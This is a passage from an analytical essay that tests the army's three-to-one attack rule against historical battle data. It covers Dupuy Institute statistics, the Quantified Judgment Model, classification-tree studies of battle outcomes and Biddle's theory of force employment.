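| Force ratio | All engagements | Attacker won | Without limited attacks | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
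| 0.25–0.49 | 9 | 22% | 8 | 25% |
| 0.50–0.99 | 77 | 42% | 62 | 52% |
| 1.00–1.49 | 150 | 55% | 133 | 62% |
| 1.50–1.99 | 123 | 59% | 108 | 66% |
| 2.00–2.49 | 56 | 71% | 49 | 80% |
| 2.50–2.99 | 53 | 83% | 48 | 83% |
| 3.00–3.49 | 48 | 69% | 40 | 70% |
| 3.50–3.98 | 30 | 77% | 29 | 76% |
| 4.06–5.87 | 66 | 65% | 55 | 73% |
| 6.06–7.90 | 17 | 88% | 17 | 88% |
| 8.20–17.87 | 22 | 100% | 17 | 100% |
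| 56.20–109.98 | Not listed | – | 2 | 100% |

The institute's heading for the full list gives 672 engagements, but the rows add up to 653. The institute removed 102 engagements to make the shorter list, whose rows do add up to its stated total of 570. Only 85 of the 102 came from rows that appear in both lists, so the other 17 must have had ratios too high for the full table. Adding the two engagements that remain in the shorter list's bottom row gives the missing 19. The omission therefore doesn't affect the win rates around 3:1.

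The engagements that the institute removed include probing attacks, in which a division sends perhaps one battalion forward to test the enemy's strength. If a division of 12,000 sends 800 soldiers against 3,000 defenders, the recorded force ratio is 4:1, even though the defenders outnumber the soldiers sent forward by nearly four to one. If the defenders drive them back, the probe is recorded as a failed attack at high odds. The institute therefore expected probes to lower the win rate mainly at high ratios. Removing these engagements raises the rate from 65% to 73% at around 5:1, but the largest rise is among outnumbered attackers, and the rates between 2.5:1 and 4:1 barely change. The coders had apparently been more willing to count limited attacks as wins at high force ratios. None of the 15 engagements removed at 0.50–0.99 had counted as a win, compared with five of the eight removed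 at 3.00–3.49.

Neither column fits the Army's claim that a defender has an even chance against an attacker with three times his strength. Attackers won 33 of the 48 engagements at 3.00–3.49. If each engagement had been a coin toss, the chance of their winning at least 33 would have been less than 1 in 100. Engagements from the same campaign are not independent, which weakens this calculation, but attackers also won most engagements in the neighbouring rows, bringing the total to 100 wins in 131 engagements between 2.50 and 3.98.

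The tables count people, but the 1991 handbook specifies three times the defender's "equivalent strength", which might mean strength adjusted for weapons and quality. The Army's claim could be true in that sense. However, the handbook cites historical experience, and nobody has produced a set of battles in which defenders won half the time at adjusted odds of 3:1.

The attackers' win rate falls from 83% to 69% just above 3:1, but more than half of that drop comes from a few engagements outside the Second World War. Within that war, the two rates are 82% and 76%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

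### Other periods and larger armies

The next table groups the records into wider bands. The figures for 1600–1900 come from The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900*, and those for the Arab-Israeli and Gulf wars come from the institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database*. The Second World War column has 557 engagements instead of 576 because all 19 missing engagements belong to that war. The campaign column leaves out limited attacks, which makes its rates somewhat higher than the others.

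| Force ratio | Battles, 1600–1900 | Divisions, Second World War | Divisions, after 1945 | Army-level campaigns, 1905–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1:1 | 54% of 94 | 29% of 59 | 68% of 22 | 67% of 21 |
| 1:1 to 2:1 | 59% of 109 | 58% of 245 | 76% of 17 | 72% of 58 |
| 2:1 to 3:1 | 52% of 23 | 77% of 92 | 82% of 11 | 67% of 27 |
| 3:1 to 4:1 | 71% of 7 | 79% of 67 | 25% of 8 | 62% of 13 |
| Above 4:1 | 70% of 10 | 78% of 94 | 63% of 8 | 100% of 15 |

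Before 1900 the force ratio seems to have made little difference. Attackers who faced more than twice their own numbers won 7 of 13 battles (54%), the same rate as attackers with a smaller disadvantage. Few battles were fought near 3:1, because both armies usually had to be willing to fight, and 88% of the battles took place at ratios between 0.4:1 and 2.5:1. Attackers won nine of the twelve battles between 2.5:1 and 3.5:1. The ratio is doubtful for one of those twelve, the Boers' attack on Majuba Hill in 1881. The database puts it at 3.43:1, but a reader of the institute's site objected that about 500 Boers had attacked about 400 British soldiers.

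The American Civil War results differ greatly from the rest of that column. Attackers won only 10 of the 40 battles fought at less than 2:1, three of the six at slightly over 2:1, and all three at 3:1 or more. The Dupuy Institute considers this war a particularly good test because the two armies had similar weapons, training and methods, and officers from the same academy. If so, attackers needed a ratio of about 2:1 for an even chance of winning, though this estimate rests on only six battles. Results were similar in the small group of engagements from the First World War and the years around it, where attackers won three of 18 below 2:1 and seven of 12 above it.

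The campaign records cover whole armies, usually of more than 60,000 people. The Dupuy Institute's *Analysis for Force Ratios using the Campaign Data Base (CaDB)* (2024) includes 196 campaigns lasting from two to 155 days, though many entries are incomplete. In the next part of the series, Lawrence (2024) listed the force ratios of 134 campaigns with a known result. No defender won at more than 4:1. Four defenders won at between 3:1 and 4:1, all of them German. Three held trenches on the Western Front, at Festubert, Loos and the Chemin des Dames, and the fourth was the garrison at Cassino.

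Lawrence concluded that force ratios work the same way for armies as for divisions. This is hard to reconcile with Davis's calculation that a 3:1 requirement in one sector becomes about 1.5:1 for a theatre, which implies that armies can win at lower ratios than divisions. Outnumbered attackers did win more often in the campaigns (14 of 21) than in the division-level list without limited attacks (34 of 72). Davis's argument predicts a difference in this direction, but with only 21 campaigns it could be chance. It could also reflect the armies involved, because the campaigns include Israel's attacks in Sinai and on the Golan Heights in 1967, and the German victory at Gazala in 1942. A proper test of Davis's argument would need data on how the troops were distributed along the front, which neither database records.

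When each campaign counts equally, attackers had nearly the same average force ratio in the campaigns they won (2.42 to 1) as in those they lost (2.24 to 1). Dividing the attackers' average strength by the defenders' average strength gives a wider gap, with 2.28 to 1 for attacker victories and 1.56 to 1 for defender victories. Lawrence treats this gap as a real difference between victory and defeat, but a few enormous campaigns can dominate such a calculation.

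Hickman's *Butcher's Bills* (2023) used a separate source, a chronicle of the wars between France and its enemies from 1792 to 1815. His 945 engagements include skirmishes, raids and sieges, because he thought collections of famous battles gave a distorted picture. His statistical model estimated how the French result depended on the two sides' numbers, Napoleon's presence, the location and a few other factors. He estimated that raising the ratio of French to enemy troops from 1:1 to 3:1 multiplied the French odds of victory by about 1.7, which turns an even chance into about 63%. The whole model explained only 6 or 7% of the variation in results.

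This agrees with the weak relationship in the institute's battles before 1900. It also agrees with an older study that Hickman reviews, D. Willard's, which found that force ratios did not explain the results of 1,088 battles between 1618 and 1905. But Hickman compared France with its enemies rather than attackers with defenders, so his results do not measure the defender's advantage.

He also reports that larger forces suffered relatively higher casualties, which is probably a mistake. He defines his force ratio as French troops divided by enemy troops in one place and the other way round in another. His measure of casualties appears to be the French percentage minus the enemy percentage. If so, the first definition would mean that larger French forces won more often and lost relatively fewer soldiers, and the second would mean the opposite. Neither definition supports both of his conclusions.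 The first is more plausible, because the French had an average advantage of 4.2:1 in their victories and 1.3:1 in their defeats.

### Do larger attacking forces lose fewer soldiers?

At a force ratio of 3:1, the three casualty rules predict exchange ratios of 3:1 (RAND, 1992), 1:1 (the umpires' rule of 1967) and 1:3 (the umpires' rule of 1958). Lawrence tested the RAND rule on the 98 division-level engagements with force ratios between 2.5:1 and 3.5:1, and his counts also help test the other two rules.

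| Attacker's losses relative to defender's | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of soldiers | 44 engagements | 30 | 24 |
| Percentage of the force per day | 71 engagements | 19 | 8 |

Only 19 engagements are in the middle of the bottom row, where the two sides lost similar percentages. Most would be there if the RAND rule were right. In 71, the attacker lost less than half the percentage that the defender did. The main exception was the Soviet army of the Second World War. Eight of the 14 attacks by forces using Soviet doctrine are among the 19, and Lawrence suspects that the rule came from Soviet experience against better-trained Germans. The rule may have suited a wargame about a Soviet invasion of Germany, but in an American attack it would greatly overstate the attacker's losses.

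The 1967 rule does slightly better, as the two sides lost roughly equal numbers in 30 engagements, although the rule was meant for armoured forces and these figures count people. Lawrence did not count how many engagements had an exchange ratio close to the third predicted by the 1958 rule. The median exchange ratio of the 98 engagements was above 0.5, so a typical result may lie between the two umpires' rules. But the results vary too much for any single ratio to describe most of them.

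These losses include prisoners, which makes the test less decisive than Lawrence suggests. A defender may lose most of his soldiers to surrender once he is beaten. The RAND rule covers only losses while both sides are still fighting, and only against prepared defences, whereas the 98 engagements include defenders in all sorts of positions.

The effect of winning is clear in the 94 campaigns whose results The Dupuy Institute's *Analysis of Force Ratios using the Campaign Data Base (CaDB)* (2024) classified in more detail. These are the averages for the four main outcomes:

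| Outcome | Campaigns | Force ratio | Attackers lost per defender lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack failed | 10 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Attack advanced | 29 | 2.69 | 1.51 |
| Attackers penetrated the defence | 21 | 2.75 | 0.64 |
| Attackers enveloped the defender | 8 | 1.86 | 0.05 |

Attackers who merely advanced lost three soldiers for every two the defenders lost. Attackers who broke through had almost the same force ratio but lost about two for every three. Those who surrounded the enemy had a lower force ratio than either group and lost one soldier for every 20 the defenders lost. Lawrence therefore thinks that numbers affect losses indirectly, by helping to decide who wins and how completely, which determines much of the exchange ratio.

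In his charts of 243 battles before 1900 and 628 modern engagements, the exchange ratio shows no clear relationship with the force ratio, and he calls the modern data "mostly just noise". Helmbold (1971), in *Air Battles and Ground Battles*, did find a regular relationship in 92 battles, mostly from the nineteenth century, but he compared the force ratio with what he called the activity ratio, a measure of the two sides' relative kill rates. Under the square law, when losses are small, the defenders' kill-rate advantage is the exchange ratio multiplied by the force ratio, so it would rise with the force ratio even if exchange ratios were random.

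Hartley's exponents, described earlier, imply only a little more than this. They imply that an attacker at 3:1 loses about 1.4 times as many soldiers for each defender lost as an attacker at 1:1. An effect this small would be very hard to see among exchange ratios that vary more than a hundredfold.

*Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) analysed the Army's version of the records, which by then covered 660 battles, and found that attackers almost always had lower casualty rates than defenders. In the institute's campaigns, the rates averaged 0.69% a day for attackers and 1.85% for defenders. These figures don't mean that attacking is safer than defending, because attackers won more often and usually had more troops, so the same number of casualties was a smaller percentage of their force.

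### Commanders choose when to attack

These win rates cover only attacks that commanders chose to make. A commander without superior numbers will usually attack only if he has some other advantage, such as surprise or better troops. Because of this selection effect, the win rate for recorded attacks at 1:1 is higher than an average attacker could expect at that ratio.

An invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose commanders have 100 opportunities to attack at 1:1 and 100 at 3:1, and could achieve surprise in 20 of each. At 1:1, an attacker wins 70% of the time with surprise and 30% without it. At 3:1, he wins 90% with surprise and 70% without. Commanders take every opportunity at 3:1, but at 1:1 they mostly attack when they can achieve surprise. They take all 20 of those opportunities and 10 of the other 80, perhaps because they have orders to attack or have misjudged the enemy.

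| Force ratio | Wins with surprise | Wins without surprise | Win rate in the records | Win rate if they always attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 14 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 57% | 38% |
| 3:1 | 18 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 74% | 74% |

In this example, a historian who had only the recorded battles would think that tripling an attacker's numbers raised its chance of winning by 17 percentage points. The true effect is 36 points for an average attacker and 40 for one without surprise. The example's recorded win rates are close to the 55% and 69% in the division-level table, but many other assumptions would produce similar rates, so the match is not evidence that the example's assumptions are right.

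The Arab-Israeli wars are the clearest real case. Outnumbered attackers won 13 of 17 engagements, while attackers with three to six times the defender's numbers won only three of 11. Israel made 16 of the 17 outnumbered attacks, including all 13 successful ones, and the institute attributes these wins to the Israeli army's much greater fighting ability. The one outnumbered Arab attack, by Iraqi forces at Tel el Hara in 1973, failed badly. The figures therefore don't show that the larger attacking forces would have done better with fewer soldiers.

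These wars account for 13 of the 32 attacker victories at force ratios of 0.50–0.99 in the combined table. Without these wars, the attackers' win rate in that row falls from 42% to 32%.

On the Eastern Front, too, a win rate that combines both armies does not apply to either one. At Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, German attackers with between 1.18 and 1.87 times the Soviet numbers won 94% of 17 engagements, while Soviet attackers with a similar advantage won about half of 11.

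Selection can also lower the win rate at high ratios. Commanders may save their largest forces for the strongest positions, and a badly outnumbered defender will often withdraw before there is a battle to record, unless he has good ground or orders to stay. The Dupuy Institute reports that American attackers in the Pacific in 1945 won all 20 engagements at ratios between 1.40:1 and 2.89:1 but failed in three of the 14 between 2.92:1 and 3.89:1. The extra troops presumably did not cause those failures.

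Numbers appear to matter more when the armies are more alike. The institute regards the German, American and British forces in France and Germany in 1944 as roughly equal in competence. Attackers there failed in all five engagements at about 1:1 or less. They won 79% of 48 engagements between 1.15:1 and 1.88:1, 90% of 21 between 1.95:1 and 2.56:1, and all 42 at higher ratios. Their success rate rises much more steeply than in the combined table, as it would if differences in quality had hidden some of the effect of numbers there. These figures still don't isolate that effect, because the Allies also controlled the air.

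How much the selection effect matters depends on who is using the tables. A defender facing equal numbers can use the attacker's 55% win rate as a rough estimate, because his enemy will also choose when to attack and will probably wait for some other advantage. A commander ordered to attack at 1:1 with ordinary troops and without surprise should expect to win less than 55% of the time. The tables don't show how much less, because they don't separate his kind of attack from the others.

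## How much is defending worth once other factors are separated out?

Trevor Dupuy estimated that defending multiplies a force's strength by about 1.3 to more than 3, depending on the terrain and how long the defender has had to prepare. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* quotes this range from his 1987 book *Understanding War*. By this estimate, a defender could hold off a force three times as strong only when the multiplier is near the top of the range.

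Raw win rates cannot confirm or refute this because of the selection effect. Dupuy used a model to try to separate the value of defending from surprise, troop quality and other advantages, and others have tried to do so with statistics.

### How the Quantified Judgment Model works

Dupuy began developing the Quantified Judgment Model, or QJM, in about 1971. It calculates a combat power for each side, and the side with more combat power wins. The Dupuy Institute's *Combat Power vs Combat Power* gives the formula:

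P = S × V × CEV

S is the strength of the force, calculated as the sum of scores for all its weapons. A weapon's score depends on factors such as range, accuracy and rate of fire. V is the product of multipliers for the circumstances of the battle, including posture, terrain, weather, air superiority and surprise. CEV, the combat effectiveness value, is a factor for human qualities such as training and leadership. Dupuy's full list has 73 variables.

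An attacking force has a posture multiplier of 1.0. Lawrence, in *The Defensive Value of Urban Terrain According to the QJM*, lists the multipliers for defenders and three of the model's 14 types of terrain. The table multiplies them together ("mixed" describes the vegetation):

| Defender's posture | Posture alone | Rolling, mixed (1.3) | Urban (1.4) | Rugged, mixed (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
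| Withdrawal | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Delay | 1.2 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.80 |
| Hasty defence | 1.3 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.95 |
| Prepared defence | 1.5 | 1.95 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| Fortified defence | 1.6 | 2.08 | 2.24 | 2.40 |

A hasty defence in a town multiplies the defender's strength by 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82. If the two sides have similar weapons and equally good troops, 10,000 defenders there can hold against up to 18,200 attackers. In fortifications on rugged, mixed ground, the multiplier is 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4, so the same 10,000 can hold against up to 24,000. These are break-even force ratios, at which the model favours neither side. The model predicts which side will win but doesn't estimate the probability.

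None of the ratios in the table reaches 3:1. To reach it, a fortified defender would need a terrain multiplier of almost 1.9 or some other advantage, such as better troops. Engel's strength multiplier of about 2.3 for Iwo Jima is close to the model's value for a fortified defence on rugged ground, though Engel's figure also includes any difference in skill and the effect of American ships and aircraft.

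Surprise can outweigh all of this for a day or two. The analyst judges whether it was complete, substantial or minor, and according to The Dupuy Institute its effects last three days, falling by a third each day. Suppose that 15,000 attackers surprise 10,000 defenders, whose fortifications and rugged ground raise their combat power to 24,000. If surprise doubles the attackers' strength on the first day, they have a combat power of 30,000 and can advance. If the extra strength fades evenly, they have 25,000 on the second day, still just enough to advance, and 20,000 on the third, when the attack stalls. If the defenders are also 20% better soldiers, their combat power is 28,800 and the attack stalls on the second day.

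These values can give very different results from other rules of thumb. Lawrence compares them with Avalon Hill's board games, in which a town doubles the defender's strength and the table of results follows the three-to-one rule. In such a game, an attacker with twice the defender's force would have a 50% chance of losing, whereas in the QJM the same attacker would advance against a hasty defence in the town, with roughly equal casualties on both sides.

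The multipliers may also depend on the size of the battle. Most of the battles behind the model involved brigades or divisions, and a reader of Lawrence's page suggested raising the defender's multiplier for smaller actions and lowering it for larger ones. He thought a company probably needs 3:1, while an army group can advance with much less than 2:1. His suggestion resembles Davis's argument about local and overall force ratios, but neither he nor Lawrence offered data to test it.

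### Fourteen battles fought again with the opposite defence

*The Value of Field Fortifications in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Hayes and colleagues, 1979), a study by Dupuy's company HERO, used the QJM to estimate how battles would have gone if the defenders had been better or worse dug in. The researchers chose 14 battles from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, eight in which the defenders had extensive fortifications and six in which they had few or none. They ran each battle through the model as it had happened, then again with the opposite level of fortification and everything else unchanged.

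The attacker has the same army in both versions of a battle, so the comparison is not distorted by commanders sending larger forces against stronger positions. These are the average rates of advance, with the historical averages for comparison:

| Comparison | Against hasty defence | Against fortified defence | Fortified as a share of hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, the eight fortified battles | 11.9 km a day | 1.4 km a day | 12% |
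| Model, the six hasty battles | 6.4 km a day | 1.1 km a day | 17% |
| History, the six hasty battles and the eight fortified ones | 6.2 km a day | 1.6 km a day | 26% |

Across all 14 battles, fortifications slowed the modelled advance to 13% of its speed against a hasty defence, though the authors put the figure at about 20% in their conclusions. Fortifications also raised the average time needed to break through from two days to six.

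Fortifications had much less effect on daily losses than on the speed of advance. The attacker's casualties rose by about 30% and the defender's fell by about 20%, so the exchange ratio moved in the defender's favour by a factor of about 1.6. Under the square law, this would be equivalent to multiplying the defender's strength by about 1.3. In the QJM's own table, moving from a hasty to a fortified defence multiplies the defender's strength by 1.23. Both multipliers are far too small to account for attackers moving seven or eight times more slowly. The model has separate rules for the speed of an advance, including a maximum for each kind of defence, which presumably account for most of the difference.

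The reruns therefore show what the QJM implies about fortifications, and they are evidence about real battles only if the model is right. Dupuy and colleagues argued that it was, because its results for the 14 battles as fought were close to the historical ones. But they had adjusted the model's constants to fit these same battles, after the original version gave losses and advances that were mostly too low. The adjusted model's average loss rates were within 11% of the historical averages, though its results for individual battles could still be far off. At Ahmadiyeh on the Golan Heights, the Syrian attackers lost 3.9% of their soldiers a day, while the adjusted model gave 2.1%.

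The historical comparison in the bottom row does not depend on the model, but it does not separate the effect of fortifications from the attackers' skill. In the four battles from 1973, Egyptian and Syrian forces attacked the fortified positions and Israeli divisions attacked the hasty ones. The Israelis advanced 12 and 14 kilometres a day, several times faster than any other attacker in the study. In the ten battles from the Second World War, attackers advanced an average of 1.9 kilometres a day against fortified defences and 2.7 against hasty ones. Their speed against fortified defences was therefore 69% of their speed against hasty ones, compared with 26% when the 1973 battles are included. Most of the apparent effect of fortifications thus came from the two Israeli attacks.

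HERO also applied the model to a surprise Soviet attack on an American corps in West Germany. The Soviets broke through a hasty defence after 43 hours, but had not broken through a fortified one when the simulation ended at 60 hours. The benefit of fortification was almost entirely the time gained, because longer and heavier fighting raised daily casualties on both sides, by a factor of 1.8 for the Soviets and 1.6 for the Americans. HERO recommended building a fortified barrier promptly and giving HERO more work to refine the method.

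### What statistics show without the model

Two theses at the US Naval Postgraduate School looked for the causes of victory in the Army's records of about 660 battles. Yigit divided 552 of the battles into 17 campaigns, which removes some of the differences between periods, and concluded that the force ratio was a valid but only probabilistic predictor of the winner. Coban's *Predicting Battle Outcomes with Classification Trees* (2001) compared the force ratio with many other factors.

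Besides troops and weapons, the records include historians' ratings of which side had better leadership, morale and so on. The table shows how often attackers won depending on who had each advantage. The last column is the square of each factor's correlation with victory, which is the share of the variation in results that the factor can account for by itself.

| Factor | Attacker had the advantage | Neither side did | Defender had it | Variation explained |
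|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 92% of 168 | 58% of 357 | 12% of 100 | 27% |
| Initiative | 75% of 416 | 34% of 185 | 0% of 24 | 20% |
| Combat effectiveness | 85% of 142 | 56% of 401 | 33% of 82 | 10% |
| Surprise | 79% of 156 | 55% of 455 | 0% of 14 | 7% |
| Morale | 83% of 132 | 54% of 483 | 20% of 10 | 7% |
| Force ratio | – | – | – | 2% |

These shares overlap and cannot be added together, since well-led armies also tended to be effective and to have the initiative. The figure for the force ratio is probably too low, because better-led attackers had slightly lower force ratios on average.

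Coban used classification trees to show how the factors work together. A classification tree divides the battles into two groups with a yes-or-no question, then divides each group again, each time using the question that best separates the attackers' victories from their defeats. Coban first built a tree using only facts such as the numbers of soldiers, tanks and guns, the attacker's tactics and the defender's posture. It identified the winner in 62% of the battles, hardly better than the 60% achieved by always naming the attacker. In three of five tests on later battles, such trees did worse than always naming the attacker.

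With the historians' ratings included, the tree was right about 82% of the battles. It used just three factors:

| Attacker had the initiative? | Better-led side | Force ratio | Attackers won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Attacker | Any | 150 of 162 |
| Yes | Neither | Above 1.1:1 | 169 of 215 |
| Yes | Neither | Below 1.1:1 | 12 of 40 |
| Yes | Defender | Any | 5 of 32 |
| No | Any | Above 3.7:1 | 23 of 37 |
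| No | Attacker | Below 3.7:1 | 15 of 22 |
| No | Neither or defender | Below 3.7:1 | 24 of 150 |

Numbers mattered a great deal when neither side was better led. Attackers with the initiative won 79% of the time when their force ratio was above 1.1:1, but only 30% of the time when it was below. Attackers without the initiative usually needed about 3.7:1 to win unless they had better leaders, which is the closest these statistics come to a three-to-one rule. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because the program chose the cutoffs that best fit these battles.

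Posture does not appear in the tree, and taken by itself, a hasty defence seems to work better than a prepared or fortified one. Attackers won 56% of battles against hasty defences, 60% against fortified ones and 66% against prepared ones. Schwartz (1990), in *A Theory and Model for the Planning of Land Combat*, found the same pattern in an older collection of 260 battles fought between 1937 and 1982. He suggested that attackers prepare thoroughly before assaulting a strong position, but rush to attack hasty defences before reinforcements arrive.

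Schwartz's figures for separate armies point to another explanation. He left out groups of fewer than five battles.

| Attacker | Wins against fortified defence | Against prepared defence | Against hasty defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 58% | 75% | 80% |
| American | 59% | 89% | 78% |
| Israeli | 77% | 83% | 81% |
| Soviet | 78% | 90% | – |
| German | – | 54% | 17% |
| All armies | 63% | 75% | 52% |

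All four armies with enough battles to compare did worse against fortified defences than against prepared ones. The British, American and Israeli armies also did worse against fortified defences than against hasty ones. The combined figure for hasty defences is low partly because it includes many failed German attacks. With the attacking army held constant, fortifications seem to help the defender by 6 to 30 percentage points compared with a prepared position. The groups are small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

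In Schwartz's statistical models, posture was the most important of the factors that multiply a side's strength. But when he combined posture with the ratio of tanks, there was about a 15% chance of seeing an effect that large even if posture made no difference, and researchers usually want less than 5%. Surprise raised the attacker's chance of success by 5 to 12 percentage points. The ratio of tanks had a significant effect, but terrain and the ratio of troops did not. Terrain may still matter, since attackers can often avoid ground they dislike.

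### Did the historians already know who had won?

The main objection to these results is that historians rated leadership, morale and initiative after the battle. A general who wins tends to look like a good leader. Robert Helmbold, who supervised the Army's database, warned Coban that the ratings might be "contaminated by already knowing the battle outcome". If so, the trees that depend on them have no value for predicting outcomes.

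Several things in the data support this suspicion. Attackers lost all 24 battles in which the defender had the initiative and all 14 in which the defender achieved surprise. Historians gave the defender better morale in only ten battles, compared with 132 for the attacker, and Coban thought the historians might have tended to credit attackers and winners with better morale. He also built a tree using only the ratio of the two sides' fractional losses, which is known only after the battle, and it identified the winner in about 78% of battles. The ratings identify the winner about as well as the losses do, which would be remarkable if the ratings reflected only what a commander could have known beforehand.

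Coban tried a more demanding test, using each run of 125 battles to predict the next one. He was right 73% of the time, or 79% if he used only battles with a clear result. But the predictions used historians' ratings of the battle being predicted, so Helmbold's objection still applies.

The QJM has a similar problem with its quality factor. To estimate it, analysts compare the combat power ratio that the model calculates with the result of the battle, and attribute the difference to the quality of the troops. If the calculated ratio is 1.2 to 1 in the attacker's favor, but he does only as well as an attacker at 0.8 to 1 should, the defender's quality factor is 1.5. This factor also absorbs any error in the other multipliers. If fortifications doubled a defender's strength instead of multiplying it by the model's 1.6, analysts would attribute the missing 25% to the defenders' skill.

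One way to detect such errors is to compare an army's performance in attack and in defence against the same enemy. If the posture multipliers were too low, each army would seem more skilful when defending than when attacking. If its quality factor were consistent in both roles, that would be good evidence that the value assigned to defending was about right.

Schwartz tested a version of the QJM with weapon scores and multipliers for terrain, posture and surprise, and it did not predict the results of his 260 battles to a statistically significant degree. His description of this version mentions no quality factor. If it lacked one, that may be why it failed, but it would also mean that the QJM's accuracy depends largely on a factor estimated from battle results. Schwartz also doubted that a weapon's relative score could stay the same from 1937 to 1982.

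Dupuy's colleagues are divided about how far to trust the numbers. Lawrence calls the calculation for towns "a game construct, not a piece of analytical work". He adds that analysts have validated the QJM as a whole three times, which gives some reason to think parts of it are close to reality, but that they have never validated it against a large set of urban battles. In the model's favour, The Dupuy Institute reports that Dupuy found no direct relationship between force ratios and casualty rates but found one with combat power ratios. This suggests that the adjustments account for something that a count of soldiers leaves out, though the argument would be stronger if none of the adjustments came from the results of the same battles.

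The Dupuy Institute also defends the QJM and its successor by citing their record of good predictions. Helmbold's remedy was to make predictions before a battle, and Dupuy did this for the 1991 Gulf War. He forecast a coalition victory with fewer American casualties than many feared, but his casualty estimates were still too high. About 150 Americans died in action. The forecast was a fair success for the model as a whole, but it is poor evidence for the posture multipliers, because so many Iraqi soldiers surrendered or fled instead of fighting from their prepared positions.

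## What did Biddle find about tactics and numbers?

Stephen Biddle concluded that superior numbers can decide a battle or make almost no difference, depending on how the two armies fight. His book *Military Power* (2004) is about force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons. He argues that since about 1917 the main task of tactics has been to stop the enemy from seeing and hitting one's soldiers, and that an army that fails at this gains little from more soldiers or better weapons.

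The historians' ratings in the Army's battle records also suggested that leadership and initiative mattered more than the force ratio, but the historians knew who had won when they gave those ratings. Biddle looked for things an observer could check without knowing the result, such as how far back a defence extended and whether its tanks stood above or below ground level.

Biddle was arguing against two established ways of predicting battles. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) says he sorted existing theories by whether they relied on numbers, technology or force employment. The three-to-one rule is a theory about numbers, while Lanchester's equations, as analysts usually apply them, count as a theory about technology because their results depend on whose weapons kill faster.

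### Why exposed soldiers die before their numbers count

By 1914, artillery and machine guns had made it suicidal for large bodies of troops to move in the open. Suppose, for example, that 3,000 attackers have to cross a kilometre of ground to reach 1,000 defenders. If they advance in lines, and the defenders' fire hits a fifth of the remaining attackers in every 100 metres, about 320 arrive. The local force ratio has fallen from 3:1 to 0.3:1. If 6,000 attack, about 640 arrive, still fewer than the defenders.

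If the attackers move in small groups from cover to cover and lose only 3% in every 100 metres, about 2,200 of the original 3,000 arrive, and they outnumber the defenders by more than two to one. The example assumes that fire hits a fixed share of the soldiers exposed to it, as shelling an area would. Under that assumption, halving the attackers' exposure helps them far more than doubling their numbers.

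Biddle's term for the methods that reduce exposure is the "modern system". For attackers, it begins with cover, which stops bullets, and concealment, which stops the enemy from seeing a target. Soldiers also have to spread out, because a small group can hide in a fold in the ground that would not hide a company. A commander cannot closely control scattered troops, so sergeants and lieutenants have to choose their own routes. While one group moves, others fire at the defenders to keep their heads down. This suppression works even if it kills nobody. Infantry, tanks and artillery have to work together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses.

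All this is slow, and an attacker who hurries gives up some of the protection. Across the front, the attacker also masses troops in a few sectors and takes risks in the others, as in Davis's calculation. Biddle adds that the massed troops must survive long enough to use their local superiority.

Defenders also need cover and concealment, as well as depth. Their positions should extend many kilometres to the rear, with a large part of the force in reserve, so that attackers who overrun the first line still face more lines while reinforcements arrive. Defenders can then counterattack when the attackers are tired and disorganised.

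Every army could read about these methods after 1918, but many have failed to adopt them. Defending in depth means letting the enemy into the country, which governments dislike. An autocrat may not want junior officers who are used to making their own decisions, and conscripts who serve briefly may never learn the skills. Biddle thinks that better weapons have therefore widened the gap between armies that can use the modern system and armies that cannot. He found surprisingly little change over the twentieth century in the results of fighting between two armies that use it.

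### How the formal model works

The appendix to *Military Power* puts the theory into equations. It had a forerunner in Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991), in *Defense at Low Force Levels*, who built a small computer model of how the number of troops per kilometre of front affects a battle. These are the main inputs to the later model:

| Input | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Numbers | Troops on each side |
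| Technology | Average date when each side's main aircraft and armoured vehicles came into service |
| Exposure | Share of the defender's forward troops who are vulnerable because they lack cover and concealment |
| Depth | Distance from the front to the back of the defences |
| Reserves | Share of the defenders held back, and how fast they can move |
| Assault velocity | Distance to the objective divided by the time from the start of preparations to arrival |
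| Assault frontage | Width of the attack |

The outputs of Biddle's model are the ground gained, the losses and the duration of the battle. He keeps them separate because armies value them differently. An army that wants few casualties, for example, may accept a longer war.

In the model, the defender does not know where the attack will come, so he spreads his forward troops evenly. The attacker chooses a sector and advances. Once the defender has identified the main attack, he moves reserves to meet it. The attackers break through if they get past the back of the defences before the reserves stop them. A fast attack leaves the defender less time to react but exposes the attackers to more fire, so there is a best speed for gaining ground.

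*Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015) applied the model to the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008. The force ratio is the same in every row of this table, which gives the model's results for the Russian attack:

| Russian assault velocity | Exposed share of Georgian forward troops | Speed of Georgian reserves | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for gaining ground | 50% | 200 km a day | Breakthrough |
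| Best for gaining ground | 10% lower | 200 km a day | Attack contained |
| Best for gaining ground | 50% | 80 km a day | Attack contained |
| Actual speed | 50% | 200 km a day | Attack contained |
| Actual speed | 95% | 200 km a day | Breakthrough |

When the defence is slightly better hidden, the same number of attackers fails instead of breaking through. In the third row, slower reserves help the defender, presumably because troops who hurry along roads are easier to hit. This conflicts with the usual view, which Davis shared, that defenders gain by getting reserves to the battle quickly.

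The first two rows also show a practical weakness. Nobody can estimate to within 10%, before a battle, what share of an army will be exposed. Epstein's model had the same problem.

### Michael and Goodwood

Biddle then examined three operations. In *Transformation*, a review of the book, Owens (2006) points out that Biddle chose cases that seemed to favour rival theories. A theory's failure counts against it more when conditions suit it best.

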